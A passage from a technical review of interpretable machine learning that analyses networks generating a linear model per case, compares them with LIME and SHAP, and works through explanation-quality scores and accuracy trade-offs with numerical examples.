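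LIME creates $K$ altered copies with attributes $x_k$ and contexts $c_k$, and fits a linear model to their logits. The proof ignores intercepts, replaces the attributes by the differences $a_k=x_k-x$ from the original case, and takes $a_k\cdot w(c_k)$ as the logit of each copy. Least squares then gives

$$\hat w=\Bigl(\sum_k a_ka_k^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_k a_ka_k^{\top}\,w(c_k),$$

which is a kind of weighted average of the coefficients generated for nearby contexts. If all these contexts are within a distance $\rho$ of the original one, it follows that

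$$\lVert\hat w-w(c)\rVert\le L\rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{\lambda_{\min}(M)},\qquad M=\frac1K\sum_k a_ka_k^{\top},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(M)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $M$. The fraction is about equal to the number of attributes if the copies vary equally in every direction, so the error disappears as $\rho$ shrinks. The theorem as stated is weaker. It says that the probability of an error larger than $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, which is true of any random error.

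Replacing the attributes by differences also removes a term that matters in practice. LIME queries the real network, whose logit for a copy is

$$x_k\cdot w(c_k)=a_k\cdot w(c_k)+x\cdot w(c_k).$$

The last term depends only on the context. If LIME alters the context and the attributes independently, as the proof assumes, this term is unrelated to the changes in the attributes, and with enough copies LIME's intercept absorbs its average. But if the context and the attributes are the same row, every change in an attribute also changes this term. LIME then includes that change in the attribute's effect, and the fit tends to the local slope.

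A result by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, confirms this. They study a version of LIME that draws copies from a normal distribution around the case and fits an ordinary linear model, without distance weights or a sparsity penalty. With many copies, its coefficients equal the average local slopes:

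$$\hat w=\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{cov}\bigl(\tilde x,f(\tilde x)\bigr)=\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla f(\tilde x)\bigr],$$

where $\tilde x$ is a random copy and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the copies.

For the thin patient, this version of LIME would give coefficients of −0.2 for body mass, 0.5 for blood pressure and 0.4 for age, which are the slopes in the table. If it could alter context and attributes independently, it would give the generated coefficients, 0.1, 0.5 and 0. Only the first set includes the effect of changing the context, so a disagreement between LIME and a generated model does not show that either is wrong.

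The theorem does not cover Al-Shedivat and colleagues' tests on SUPPORT2 and the film reviews, because the attributes in those tests came from the context and cannot change independently of it.

### Explanations fitted to noise

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also tested what happens when the attributes are bad, using handwritten digits from MNIST and film reviews from IMDB. The context was still the original image or text, left intact. The attributes were a reduced image or a summary of its edges for the digits, and word counts or topics for the reviews. In one test the researchers added increasing random noise to the attributes, and in the other they kept only a random selection of them.

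LIME used the damaged attributes to explain ordinary deep networks that saw only the intact context. Its linear models reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly even when the attributes were essentially pure noise. The contextual explanation network, however, became less accurate as the noise increased or the number of attributes fell. This loss of accuracy would have warned its users that the attributes were poor, whereas LIME's users would have seen an explanation that fit well despite being based on noise.

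A linear model can easily fit a classifier's outputs on copies of a case altered with noise. A confident classifier gives nearly all the copies the same class, which the linear model can reproduce with its intercept alone. With hundreds of pixels or thousands of words as attributes, the model can also fit many copies by chance. LIME's users would learn more from the fit if they measured it on new copies and compared it with the fit of a model that has only an intercept.

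The noise test is also harsher than LIME's usual application, because LIME's attributes normally describe exactly what the black box receives. It is more relevant when the attributes come from a separate source, such as a survey used to explain predictions from satellite images.

The contextual network's accuracy falls when the attributes are noisy, which is a useful warning but not a guaranteed one. An intact image of a digit is enough to identify it, so the generator could have ignored the noisy attributes and predicted with the intercept. The fall in accuracy shows that these trained networks did rely on their attributes. Designers of other systems could run the same check by replacing the attributes with noise and retraining. If the accuracy stays the same, the original accuracy is no evidence that the coefficients mean anything.

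### Concepts that a network has to learn

An explanation also needs attributes that people understand, and pixels are poor ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that the concepts their self-explaining network learns should preserve the relevant information, overlap as little as possible, and have an immediate meaning for people. Training the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts addresses the first requirement, and a sparsity penalty addresses the second.

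Training cannot ensure that the concepts mean something to people, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show users the training images in which each concept is strongest. In their digit network, one concept appeared mostly in diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens, and another in a decorative form of the digit 2. On colour photographs, the network mistook a deer for a ship, and the explanation pointed to a concept associated with blue backgrounds. Such explanations are more helpful than a map of pixels, but the researchers guessed the concepts' names from a few examples.

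Small changes to an image can also make the concepts misleading. When Zheng and colleagues altered a 9 so that its concepts resembled those of a 2, the network still classified it as a 9, and the coefficients hardly changed. They could do the same across the test set, often bringing an image's concepts closer to those of a different digit than the concepts of two unaltered images of the same digit were to each other.

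Zheng and colleagues had expected the coefficients to change too, and could not explain why they did not. The result suggests that the concepts had little influence on the choice between these two digits. The network predicted a 9 both from the concepts of a 9 and from concepts similar to those of a 2, with nearly the same coefficients. The coefficients may have encoded the class. Researchers could test this by giving each image the concepts of another digit while keeping its own coefficients, and counting how often the prediction changes.

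Zheng and colleagues also attacked a network that uses the same coefficients for every image, so the attack could not change them. The network explains an image by its distances from 15 learned prototypes. An unaltered image of a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the closest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, but the network still predicted a 2. Stable coefficients therefore don't protect the explanation if the quantities they multiply are unstable.

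### Equations over named concepts

Concepts are easier to understand if people or a language model name them in advance. *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that generates a linear equation over such concepts for each text. For posts about depression, a language model proposed six concepts, including hopelessness, fatigue and sleep disturbances, and judged whether each post contained them. A reader can correct a wrong judgement and see how the prediction changes.

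The wording of a concept sets its reference value. Suppose a restaurant review praises the food and criticises the service, and the concepts are "good food" and "good service". With invented weights of 0.7 and 0.6 and an intercept of 0.1, the score is

$$0.1+0.7\times1+0.6\times0=0.8 .$$

The bad service adds no term of its own to the score, because the concept "good service" is absent. It can lower the score only by changing the intercept or the weight for food. If the concept were "bad service", the complaint could appear in the explanation with a negative weight.

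A coefficient with a clear name can also depend on more than the concept it is named after. The network generates the coefficient for "good food" from a list of numbers that it computes from the review, and these numbers can contain information about the service or the reviewer's general mood. The coefficient may then be high because the whole review is enthusiastic.

More recent systems still combine concepts in this way. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) generates weights for each case but learns the concepts without labels, so users again have to work out what the concepts mean. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) notes that most interpretability research uses a simple linear model to combine concepts, and lists mixtures of linear models among the few exceptions.

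### An electrocardiogram with 60,000 coefficients

Some designers apply the generated model directly to a raw signal. *ECG-IMN* (Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues, 2026) extends mesomorphic networks to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Each recording has 12 signals, called leads, measured 500 times a second for ten seconds. The network generates a coefficient for each of the 60,000 voltages.

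What a measurement means depends on when the recording started. The voltage at 2.1 seconds may fall on the peak of a heartbeat in one patient and between beats in another. The deep network has to locate the heartbeats and place the linear model's coefficients to match, so much of the diagnosis happens inside the network, which a cardiologist cannot read.

Thambawita and colleagues make the result easier to read by adding up the contributions within short windows, such as half a second. This removes rapid fluctuations, but it can also hide evidence. If one wave contributes +0.8 and the next −0.8, a window containing both sums to zero. A half-second window covers half a heartbeat at 60 beats a minute and a whole one at 120. The researchers plan to adapt the windows to each patient's heart rate.

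The system standardises each lead separately within each recording, so a contribution measures voltage relative to the patient's own average in that lead. Cardiologists usually measure from the flat line between heartbeats, which is a different level. Standardising also removes the absolute size of the waves, and unusually large voltages are one sign of an enlarged heart muscle. Both the interpretable network and an ordinary one did worse on this disease than on the other three tested. The loss of absolute voltage may be one reason, and training on unstandardised signals would test this.

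An interactive tool lets users remove a lead or a segment and see the new probability. If the tool keeps the original coefficients, the change in probability shows what the removed part contributed to the sum, but if the network generates new coefficients for the altered signal, the change shows how much the whole system depended on that part.

Thambawita and colleagues have not yet compared their maps with regions that experts mark as relevant. Even a close match would show only that the network relies on the right regions, and a cardiologist also wants to know what is abnormal there. Dividing the inputs differently could show this. The full signal could be the context, and the attributes could be measurements cardiologists already use, such as the width of the main spike or the height of the segment after it. Each coefficient would then apply to a quantity that a cardiologist can check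 and dispute.

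## Measuring the quality of the explanations

Researchers usually judge explanations by computed scores, because trials with people are slow and expensive. Each score answers a narrow question, so the same explanation can do well on one and badly on another. The thin patient from the previous section shows how. The clinic's network computes the logit

$$f(x)=-1+(0.4+0.3\,x_{\text{mass}})\,x_{\text{mass}}+(0.3+0.2\,x_{\text{age}})\,x_{\text{pressure}},$$

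and the patient has a body mass of −1, a blood pressure of 2 and an age of 1, all in standard deviations from the average. The logit is −0.1. The table scores three possible explanations of it. The last one has the right signs and proportions, but all its effects are ten times too small.

| Explanation | Mass, pressure, age | Scaled infidelity | Correlation with deletion effects | Worst-case change | F1 |
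|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated coefficients | 0.1, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.911 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Local slopes | −0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Local slopes divided by ten | −0.02, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.996 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

Lower is better for scaled infidelity and worst-case change, and higher is better for the other two. The slopes divided by ten are useless for predicting the effect of a treatment, but they equal or beat the correct slopes on every score except infidelity.

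### Infidelity

Infidelity measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of changing the attributes. If $e$ is the vector of coefficients in the explanation and $d$ is a random change, it is

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(e\cdot d-(f(x+d)-f(x))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Larger changes produce larger errors, so Hammer and colleagues divide by the variance of the changes and call the result scaled infidelity. For small, independent changes, it is approximately $\lVert e-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the coefficients and the local slopes. The patient's generated coefficients differ from the local slopes by 0.3 for body mass and 0.4 for age, so the scaled infidelity is approximately $0.09+0.16=0.25$.

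If the changes are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, each of the three scores rises by $0.31\sigma^2$, because the patient's risk does not follow a straight line. At $\sigma=1$, even the exact slopes score 0.31. Subhash and colleagues note that LIME's coefficients are optimal by this measure, but that holds only if the test weights its changes as LIME does.

Infidelity detects wrong signs and sizes, but not whether the network is right about heart disease. A high value also does not mean that the generated model's arithmetic is wrong.

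### Deletion, and what to put in the gap

A deletion test replaces an attribute with a neutral value and records how the output changes. Setting the patient's measurements to the average one at a time raises the logit by 0.1 for body mass, and lowers it by 1.0 for blood pressure and 0.4 for age. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare such effects with the relevance that the explanation gives each attribute. With contributions as the measure of relevance, the score is the correlation across attributes

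$$\operatorname{corr}_j\bigl(|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus j})|,\ |e_jx_j|\bigr),$$

where $x_{\setminus j}$ is the case with attribute $j$ replaced. The generated coefficients score 0.911 even though they miss age completely. Dividing the slopes by ten does not affect their score, because a correlation ignores scale. Scores based on rankings have the same blind spot.

Other tests delete several attributes one at a time, starting with the one that supports the prediction most. Eisenberg and colleagues record the total fall in the predicted class's probability after each deletion, then compute the rank correlation between that fall and the number of deletions. The score is 1 if every deletion lowers the probability further.

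The rank correlation between the number of attributes deleted and the total fall in the logit can be high for a bad order. All three explanations of the patient's logit put blood pressure first, then age, then body mass. Deleting them in that order lowers the logit by 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9 in total, which gives a rank correlation of −0.87. The reverse order first raises the logit by 0.1, then lowers it by 0.3 and 0.9 in total, which gives a perfect score of 1. Deleting blood pressure causes nearly all of the fall, so when it is deleted first, later deletions add nothing. Measuring the size of the change avoids this problem. Subhash and colleagues describe one such measure, comprehensiveness, which is the absolute change in the output when the most important attributes are missing. With one deletion, it is 1.0 if blood pressure is deleted and 0.1 if body mass is.

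The replacement value can change the result as much as the explanation does. Replacing the patient's body mass with the average raises the logit by 0.1, but averaging the logit over all patients' body masses raises it by 0.4, because the formula contains the square of body mass and both very thin and very heavy patients have high scores.

When attributes are correlated, the evaluator must also choose whether to account for the correlation. Suppose age and blood pressure have a correlation of 0.5. The expected blood pressure for this patient's age is then half a standard deviation above average, and using that value instead of the average lowers the logit by 0.75 instead of 1.0. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, recommend ignoring such correlations to explain why a model refused a loan, and accounting for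 them to learn about the data. Accounting for them can give importance to attributes that the model does not use.

### Remove and retrain

Deletion can confront a network with cases unlike any in its training data, such as an 80-year-old with the blood pressure of a child. Its output there may be arbitrary. Remove-and-retrain, known as ROAR, avoids this by training a new network on data from which the most important attributes are missing. If $A_k$ is the accuracy after removing the top $k$ attributes of every case and retraining, a good explanation makes

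$$A_0-A_k$$

grow quickly with $k$. Researchers plot this curve or summarise it by the area under it.

The retrained network may find a substitute for a removed attribute. If the clinic's table also contained a second blood pressure reading, a new network could use it, and accuracy would hardly fall after the first reading was removed. The test would suggest that the first reading was unimportant, although it added a full point to this patient's logit in the original network. ROAR therefore measures what information the data contain, and only indirectly what the original network did. Liu and colleagues warn that ROAR may be inaccurate when attributes are highly correlated. It also requires an explanation for every training case and a new network for every value of $k$.

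### Worst-case stability

Subhash and colleagues give the stability measure that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced as

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\ \frac{\lVert e(x')-e(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert},$$

the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the case. For the patient, the coefficients change fastest with body mass, by 0.3 per standard deviation. The slopes change by 0.6, so they are less stable even though they describe the network's response better. Dividing them by ten improves the score tenfold, which is why some researchers use the percentage change instead.

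A model with the same coefficients for everyone has a perfect score of zero. A ReLU network's coefficients can jump at a boundary between two linear pieces, and the ratio then has no upper limit for cases close to the boundary. An average over random nearby cases is easier to compute and gives less weight to isolated jumps, but a patient near a jump may still get a misleading explanation.

### Recovering known attributes

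In artificial data, the researcher knows which attributes determined each outcome. If $S$ is that set and $A$ is the set the explanation selects, the usual score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|A\cap S|}{|A|+|S|}.$$

The patient's logit depends on all three attributes. The generated coefficients select two of them, so $F_1=4/5$. The score does not account for the sign or size of the coefficients.

A score may be low because the explanation describes the network badly or because the network learned something other than the true formula. *XAI-Units* (2025) separates these causes by pairing each artificial data set with a hand-built network of perfect accuracy, so the right explanation of the network is also known. This works for post-hoc methods, but a mesomorphic network has to be tested on what it learned itself.

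### Mesomorphic networks on XAI-Bench

XAI-Bench, a software library by Liu and colleagues, generates artificial data with a known distribution, so it can calculate the expected values that deletion tests need instead of estimating them. The outcome is a linear function of the attributes, a sum of curves, or a sum of steps. When Liu and colleagues compared post-hoc methods on these data, the best method depended heavily on the score used. A method called breakDown correlated worst with the true Shapley values, the game-theoretic shares that SHAP estimates, but scored best on monotonicity, which checks the effects of adding attributes in order of importance. Its monotonicity was still only 0.562, compared with 0.525 for random coefficients.

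Kadra and colleagues tested their mesomorphic network against eight other explanation methods, using five scores on three data sets with uncorrelated attributes. The network and Kernel SHAP each came first or joint first in seven of the 15 comparisons. The network had the lowest infidelity on the curved and stepped data. Its explanations had a correlation of 0.987 with deletion effects on the linear data but only 0.621 on the curved data, where Kernel SHAP reached 0.970. Scores fell for all methods when the attributes were correlated.

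Hammer and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with Local Fidelity Regularization, the penalty that makes each generated model predict the network's output for nearby cases. The methods mostly performed alike on the scores that depend on ranking, with overlapping margins of error. On the stepped data, however, the penalty raised the original network's correlation with the Shapley values from 0.34 to 0.81, about the same as LIME's 0.82. Random coefficients had the highest monotonicity on two of the three data sets, so that score is of little use here.

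Scaled infidelity separated the methods much more clearly:

| Data | Random coefficients | LIME | SHAP | Mesomorphic network | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Curved | 6.00 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Stepped | 8.81 | 3.20 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 0.13 |

The scores for random coefficients can be used to estimate what an explanation of all zeros would score. The random coefficients have a variance of 1, so if the test changes the attributes independently, they should score on average 1 more per attribute than zeros would. On the linear data, zeros should score about 1, because XAI-Bench gives the outcome a variance of 1. Comparing this with the score for random coefficients implies that there are five attributes, so zeros should score about 3.8 on the stepped data. LIME's 3.20 is only slightly better than that, and the original mesomorphic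 network's 3.95 is no better.

The same estimate also shows coefficient collapse in another test. With a plain multilayer generator, the original network scored 0.96 on the linear data, almost exactly what coefficients of zero would score. It had probably put the prediction into its intercept, as in Hammer and colleagues' simulation. The penalty lowered the score to 0.07.

However, the penalty trains the network for almost the same quantity that the test measures. Since $f(x)=b(x)+w(x)\cdot x$, the gap that it squares for a nearby point $\tilde x$ is

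$$f(\tilde x)-b(x)-w(x)\cdot\tilde x=\bigl(f(\tilde x)-f(x)\bigr)-w(x)\cdot(\tilde x-x),$$

which is the error in the infidelity formula with $d=\tilde x-x$. Only the choice of nearby points and the scaling differ. The low score confirms that the training worked, but the improved Shapley correlation is more independent evidence that the coefficients became more informative.

The comparison with LIME is also uneven, because LIME was applied to an ordinary network that had learned steep steps, while the penalised network could lower its score by smoothing them out. Hammer and colleagues do not report prediction errors for these data, so it is unclear how much the smoothing reduced accuracy. Applying LIME to the penalised network would show how much of the advantage comes from the generated coefficients.

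The result of 0.13 also depends on the residual generator. With three other generators, the penalty lowered the score on the stepped data from 4.47 to 3.45, from 19.11 to 3.61 and from 3.12 to 2.34, but the remaining errors are large.

The two studies' scores are not comparable, although both used XAI-Bench. On the linear data, random coefficients had a faithfulness of 0.004 in Kadra and colleagues' tests and 0.58 in Hammer and colleagues'. Some of Hammer and colleagues' retraining scores exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so the two groups must have used the same names for scores they computed differently.

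### How well TICL³ finds the right attributes

Eisenberg and colleagues tested TICL³, which fits a linear model to similar past cases, on four artificial classification tasks. In the first three, the sign of one of 11 attributes, the gate, decides which of two formulas determines the outcome. In the fourth, two hidden groups follow different formulas, and 46 of the 50 attributes are irrelevant. Each method could select as many attributes as the true set contained. The table gives F1, and its last row gives the expected score for picking attributes at random:

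| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICL³ | 0.512 | 0.540 | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.539 |
| MAPLE | 0.408 | 0.480 | 0.455 | 0.624 | 0.492 |
| Logistic regression | 0.422 | 0.343 | 0.491 | 0.493 | 0.437 |
| LIME on the foundation model | 0.517 | 0.640 | 0.713 | 0.964 | 0.709 |
| Random choice | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

TICL³ had the best average among the models that make their own predictions, and MAPLE scored highest on the fourth task. But on the third task TICL³ scored only 0.10 above chance, and MAPLE did no better than chance. LIME and the three other post-hoc methods scored higher than TICL³ on every task. They explained the foundation model that TICL³ uses to find similar cases, so that model had evidently learned more about the relevant attributes than the linear models fitted to its predictions could express.

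The test is partly unfair to local linear models because it always counts the gate as a true attribute. If all the similar cases are on the same side of the gate, its correct local coefficient is close to zero, like age in the patient's equation. This explains only part of the shortfall, since a method that found every true attribute except the gate and chose a wrong attribute in its place would still score 0.73 on the first two tasks and 0.80 on the third.

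The formulas contain products and squares, which are difficult for a linear model fitted to 400 neighbours. If the outcome depends on $x_1x_2$, the effect of $x_1$ is positive for cases with a positive $x_2$ and negative for the others. These effects cancel out unless $x_2$ has the same sign for most of the neighbours.

### Scores on real data

With real data nobody knows the true attributes, so Eisenberg and colleagues used other scores. They took 50 cases from each of ten data sets and compared TICL³'s contributions with post-hoc explanations of the same TICL³ predictor:

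| Explanation | Deletion | Reproduces the prediction | Matches the true classes | Change between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICL³'s contributions | 0.470 | 88.6% | 69.7% | 0.032 |
| LIME | 0.449 | 81.3% | 60.1% | 0.032 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.384 | 70.8% | 55.5% | 0.037 |
| REAL-X | 0.534 | 50.0% | 47.6% | 0.004 |

The deletion score is the rank correlation described above, with training averages as replacements. For the next two columns, the researchers kept at most ten top-ranked attributes of each case and replaced the rest with averages. For one column, they trained a simple linear classifier to reproduce TICL³'s predictions from what was left. For the other, they sorted the cases into clusters and compared these with the true classes. The last column measures how much the explanation changes between a case and its three nearest neighbours in the test data.

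TICL³ did best on both tests of the selected attributes and second best on deletion. REAL-X did best on deletion and stability but reproduced only half of the predictions. A high stability score is weak evidence of a good explanation, because an explanation that barely changes from case to case is automatically stable.

Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in the selection tests. The retained attributes differ between cases, so the classifier can learn from which ones remain as well as from their values. Selector networks could signal a digit with the position of a single pixel in the same way. The researchers did not run a control that gave the classifier only the positions, which would have measured the effect.

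### A worse model with better scores

Eisenberg and colleagues also removed parts of TICL³ and repeated the tests on the same ten data sets:

| Version | Accuracy | Cases with an explanation | Deletion | Reproduces the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared linear model only | 76.1% | 100% | 0.610 | 95.4% |
| Local models only | 90.2% | 68% | 0.521 | 70.7% |
| TICL³, 400 neighbours | 89.9% | 100% | 0.530 | 88.8% |
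| TICL³, 30 neighbours | 91.2% | 100% | 0.399 | 81.6% |

TICL³'s deletion score is 0.530 here but 0.470 in the previous table because that table used only the cases for which every method had a valid score.

The shared model has by far the lowest accuracy but the best scores in the last two columns. It does well in those columns because it uses one fixed set of coefficients. Deleting an attribute lowers the linear score by exactly that attribute's contribution, so the score keeps falling until no positive contributions remain. TICL³ finds new neighbours and fits new coefficients after each deletion, which can move the prediction in either direction. A linear classifier can also approximate another linear classifier more easily than a collection of local ones.

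An explanation score reported without accuracy shows only how well the explanation fits its own model. A hospital that chose by the deletion score would pick a model that misclassifies 24% of cases over one that misclassifies 10%. The score is a reason to prefer one model only when the alternatives are about equally accurate, as with 400 and 30 neighbours. Using 400 neighbours instead of 30 lowers accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and improves the deletion score by 0.13 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.23).

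The number of valid cases also matters because the deletion score leaves out cases without an explanation instead of counting them as failures. The local models provide no explanation for 32% of the cases, yet they score almost as well as TICL³ on deletion.

### Experiments with people

Liu and colleagues call trials with people the only foolproof way to evaluate explanations, and intend their library for finding faults before such trials. The best-known trial of linear models is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models made the same predictions, but used either two or eight attributes and either displayed or hid their coefficients.

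People who saw a model with two attributes and visible coefficients were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see the coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Simulating a model and catching its errors are different skills, and a design that helps with one may harm the other.

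Those coefficients were the same for every apartment, so participants could get used to them. A generated model has new coefficients for each case, so the reader has more to take in and practice helps less. The user study of ExpO came closer to this setting because participants saw a new linear explanation after every change to a house, but those explanations were post-hoc fits. Neither experiment tested coefficients that a network generates for each case and then uses to predict. Kadra, Hammer and Eisenberg and their colleagues relied only on computed scores.

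A suitable experiment would show people the generated model for one patient and ask what the whole system would predict after a specific change in that patient's inputs. A careful reader of the thin patient's coefficients would expect a gain of half a standard deviation in body mass to raise the logit by 0.05, but the logit falls by 0.025. Comparing these readers' answers with those of people who saw the local slopes, or one fixed logistic regression, would show which kind of coefficient helps people predict the system's output. Including some patients for whom the system is badly wrong would test whether readers notice the errors.

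## What interpretability costs in accuracy

Requiring every prediction to come from a linear model does not in itself make the predictions less accurate. Suppose the context includes the attributes, and let $f$ be any function, such as the output of the best black box available. Choose the coefficients $w(x)$ in any way at all, even at random, and let the generator produce the intercept

$$b(x)=f(x)-w(x)\cdot x .$$

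The generated model then predicts $b(x)+w(x)\cdot x=f(x)$ for every case. Even without an intercept, the coefficients $w_j(x)=f(x)\,x_j/\lVert x\rVert^2$ give the same prediction for every case with at least one nonzero attribute.

A generated linear model can match a deep network's accuracy whether or not its coefficients mean anything. If it is less accurate, either training produced a worse solution or the designer restricted the generator to make the coefficients readable.

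### How each restriction leads back to plain regression

A small example shows what these restrictions can cost. Let the outcome be $x_1x_2$, where both attributes are independent and have a standard normal distribution. A regression with fixed coefficients can do no better than predict zero for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 1. A generator that sees $x_2$ and gives $x_1$ the coefficient $x_2$ has an error of zero. Each restriction in the table gives an error between these two:

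| Restriction | Mild version | Error | Strict version | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary without blending | 16 vectors | 0.01 | 2 vectors | 0.36 |
| Budget for the average size of the coefficients | three-quarters of the full size | 0.04 | half | 0.18 |
| Flatness penalty | $\gamma=0.1$ | 0.01 | $\gamma=1$ | 0.25 |
| Separate context, correlated with $x_2$ | correlation 0.95 | 0.10 | correlation 0.8 | 0.36 |

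If the generator must choose one of two dictionary vectors for each case, the best fit gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 0.80 when $x_2$ is positive and −0.80 when it is negative. With only one vector, the model reduces to plain regression. But if the generator can blend vectors, two with coefficients of −4 and 4 are almost enough for a perfect fit, so dictionary size alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

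The budget works like the contextual lasso, with $x_2$ as the context and $x_1$ as the only attribute. Halving the average size of the coefficients sets 38% of them to zero. If the context also included $x_1$ and the budget did not cover the intercept, the generator could instead put $x_1x_2$ into the intercept and set every coefficient to zero. The error would be zero but the coefficients would explain nothing, so sparsity can lead to a black box instead of a plain regression.

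Suppose the network can output only a multiple $a\,x_1x_2$, and the flatness penalty compares its tangent plane with its output after independent changes of one standard deviation in each attribute. The mean squared gap is $a^2$, so training minimises $(1-a)^2+\gamma a^2$, which gives $a=1/(1+\gamma)$. A very strong penalty therefore pushes the prediction towards zero. On real data, a flatness penalty can reduce accuracy much less; the self-explaining network lost 0.4 percentage points on handwritten digits.

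In the last row, the linear model uses $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the generator receives only a third variable $c$, whose correlation with $x_2$ is $\rho$. The best coefficient for $x_1$ is $\rho c$, and the error is $1-\rho^2$. Keeping the context separate from the linear model's inputs therefore loses no accuracy if the right coefficients can be inferred from the context, but loses a lot if they can't.

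### Early results on images and film reviews

The first experiments suggested that readable coefficients were free. Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested contextual explanation networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. As in their test with noisy attributes, the context was the full image, and the attributes were the pixels of a reduced image or a summary of its edges. The table gives the percentage of errors, averaged over five runs:

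| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on pixels | 8.00 | 60.1 |
| Linear model on edges | 2.98 | 48.6 |
| Mixture of experts on edges | 1.10 | 11.7 |
| Deep network on the full image | 0.75 | 9.4 |
| Contextual explanation network, pixels | 0.76 | 9.6 |
| Contextual explanation network, edges | 0.73 | 9.2 |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so the version with edges classified two more images correctly than the plain deep network on MNIST and 20 more on CIFAR-10.

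These figures do not show that the accuracy came from the attributes. A generator that outputs only intercepts is an ordinary deep network, so the plain network's accuracy also shows what the context can achieve alone. Adding the edges and their coefficients improved on it by only 0.02 and 0.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, switching from pixels to edges lowered the linear model's error by 11.5 points but the contextual network's by only 0.4, which also suggests that the generator did most of the classifying. The dictionary could not have prevented this, because ten vectors, each with a large intercept for one class and no other coefficients, can reproduce almost any ten-class classifier when the generator blends them. Accuracy fell when the researchers added noise to the attributes, so the trained networks used them to some extent, but that test does not show how much the attributes contributed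 when they were clean.

The film reviews came from IMDB, with 25,000 labelled reviews for training and validation and 25,000 for testing. The contextual network misclassified 5.92% of the test reviews when the attributes were counts of the 5,000 most frequent words, and 6.25% when they were 100 topics. The best earlier result in the comparison was 5.94%, from a method that also learned from 50,000 unlabelled reviews. But the comparison does not isolate the linear step's effect on accuracy, because Al-Shedivat and colleagues took the competing results from other papers and did not list a result for their own text network without the generated model.

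Al-Shedivat and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary and found that a small sparsity penalty helped to prevent overfitting even with very many vectors. They then trained on 1% to 20% of the MNIST data and 2% to 40% of the reviews. The contextual networks needed far fewer examples than the plain ones to come close to their best accuracy, and training took fewer passes through the data. They conclude that predicting through a linear model prevents overfitting, but the contextual networks may also have done better because they received extra inputs. In addition to the image or text given to the plain networks, they had edge summaries, word counts or topics, which help most when there are too few examples to learn such features. Giving the plain networks the same inputs would separate the two explanations.

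### Thirty-five tables

Kadra and colleagues ran a broader test on the AutoML benchmark, a collection of 35 classification problems with between 690 and 539,383 rows. They tuned each method for up to 100 trials or one day, ranked the methods by AUC on every data set, and averaged the ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would allow. A Nemenyi test then treats two methods as different only if their average ranks are at least

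$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

apart, where $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ the number of data sets and $q$ a constant from a statistical table.

Among the interpretable models, the mesomorphic network had the best average rank, significantly better than logistic regression and decision trees. It did not differ significantly from CatBoost or from TabResNet, the same residual network used as a black box. It ranked significantly higher than random forests and TabNet, which selects attributes for each case. On 18 two-class problems, it also beat neural additive models, which pass each attribute through its own network and add up the results.

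This test can miss real differences, because with five methods and 35 data sets, two methods' average ranks must differ by about 1.03 to be significantly different. Kadra and colleagues also publish the AUC of every method on every data set with default settings, so we can count the data sets on which each method does better. A positive median difference in the table favours the mesomorphic network. CatBoost failed to run on one of the 35 data sets.

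| Compared with | Mesomorphic network better | Equal | Worse | Median difference in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 27 | 3 | 5 | +0.012 |
| Random forest | 17 | 3 | 15 | 0.000 |
| TabResNet | 7 | 8 | 20 | −0.001 |
| CatBoost | 7 | 4 | 23 | −0.0035 |

If the mesomorphic network and CatBoost were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 7 would have about a 1 in 200 chance of occurring. For 20 to 7, the chance is about 1 in 50. The mesomorphic network therefore seems slightly less accurate than the black boxes, though the difference is usually too small to matter.

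The loss is larger on very wide tables. The mesomorphic network scored 0.030 lower than TabResNet on a table with about 4,300 columns. It scored 0.021 lower on one with about 7,200 columns and ten classes, where the generator has to output about 72,000 coefficients per case. There are exceptions, such as marketing data with 230 attributes, on which the mesomorphic network scored 0.038 higher.

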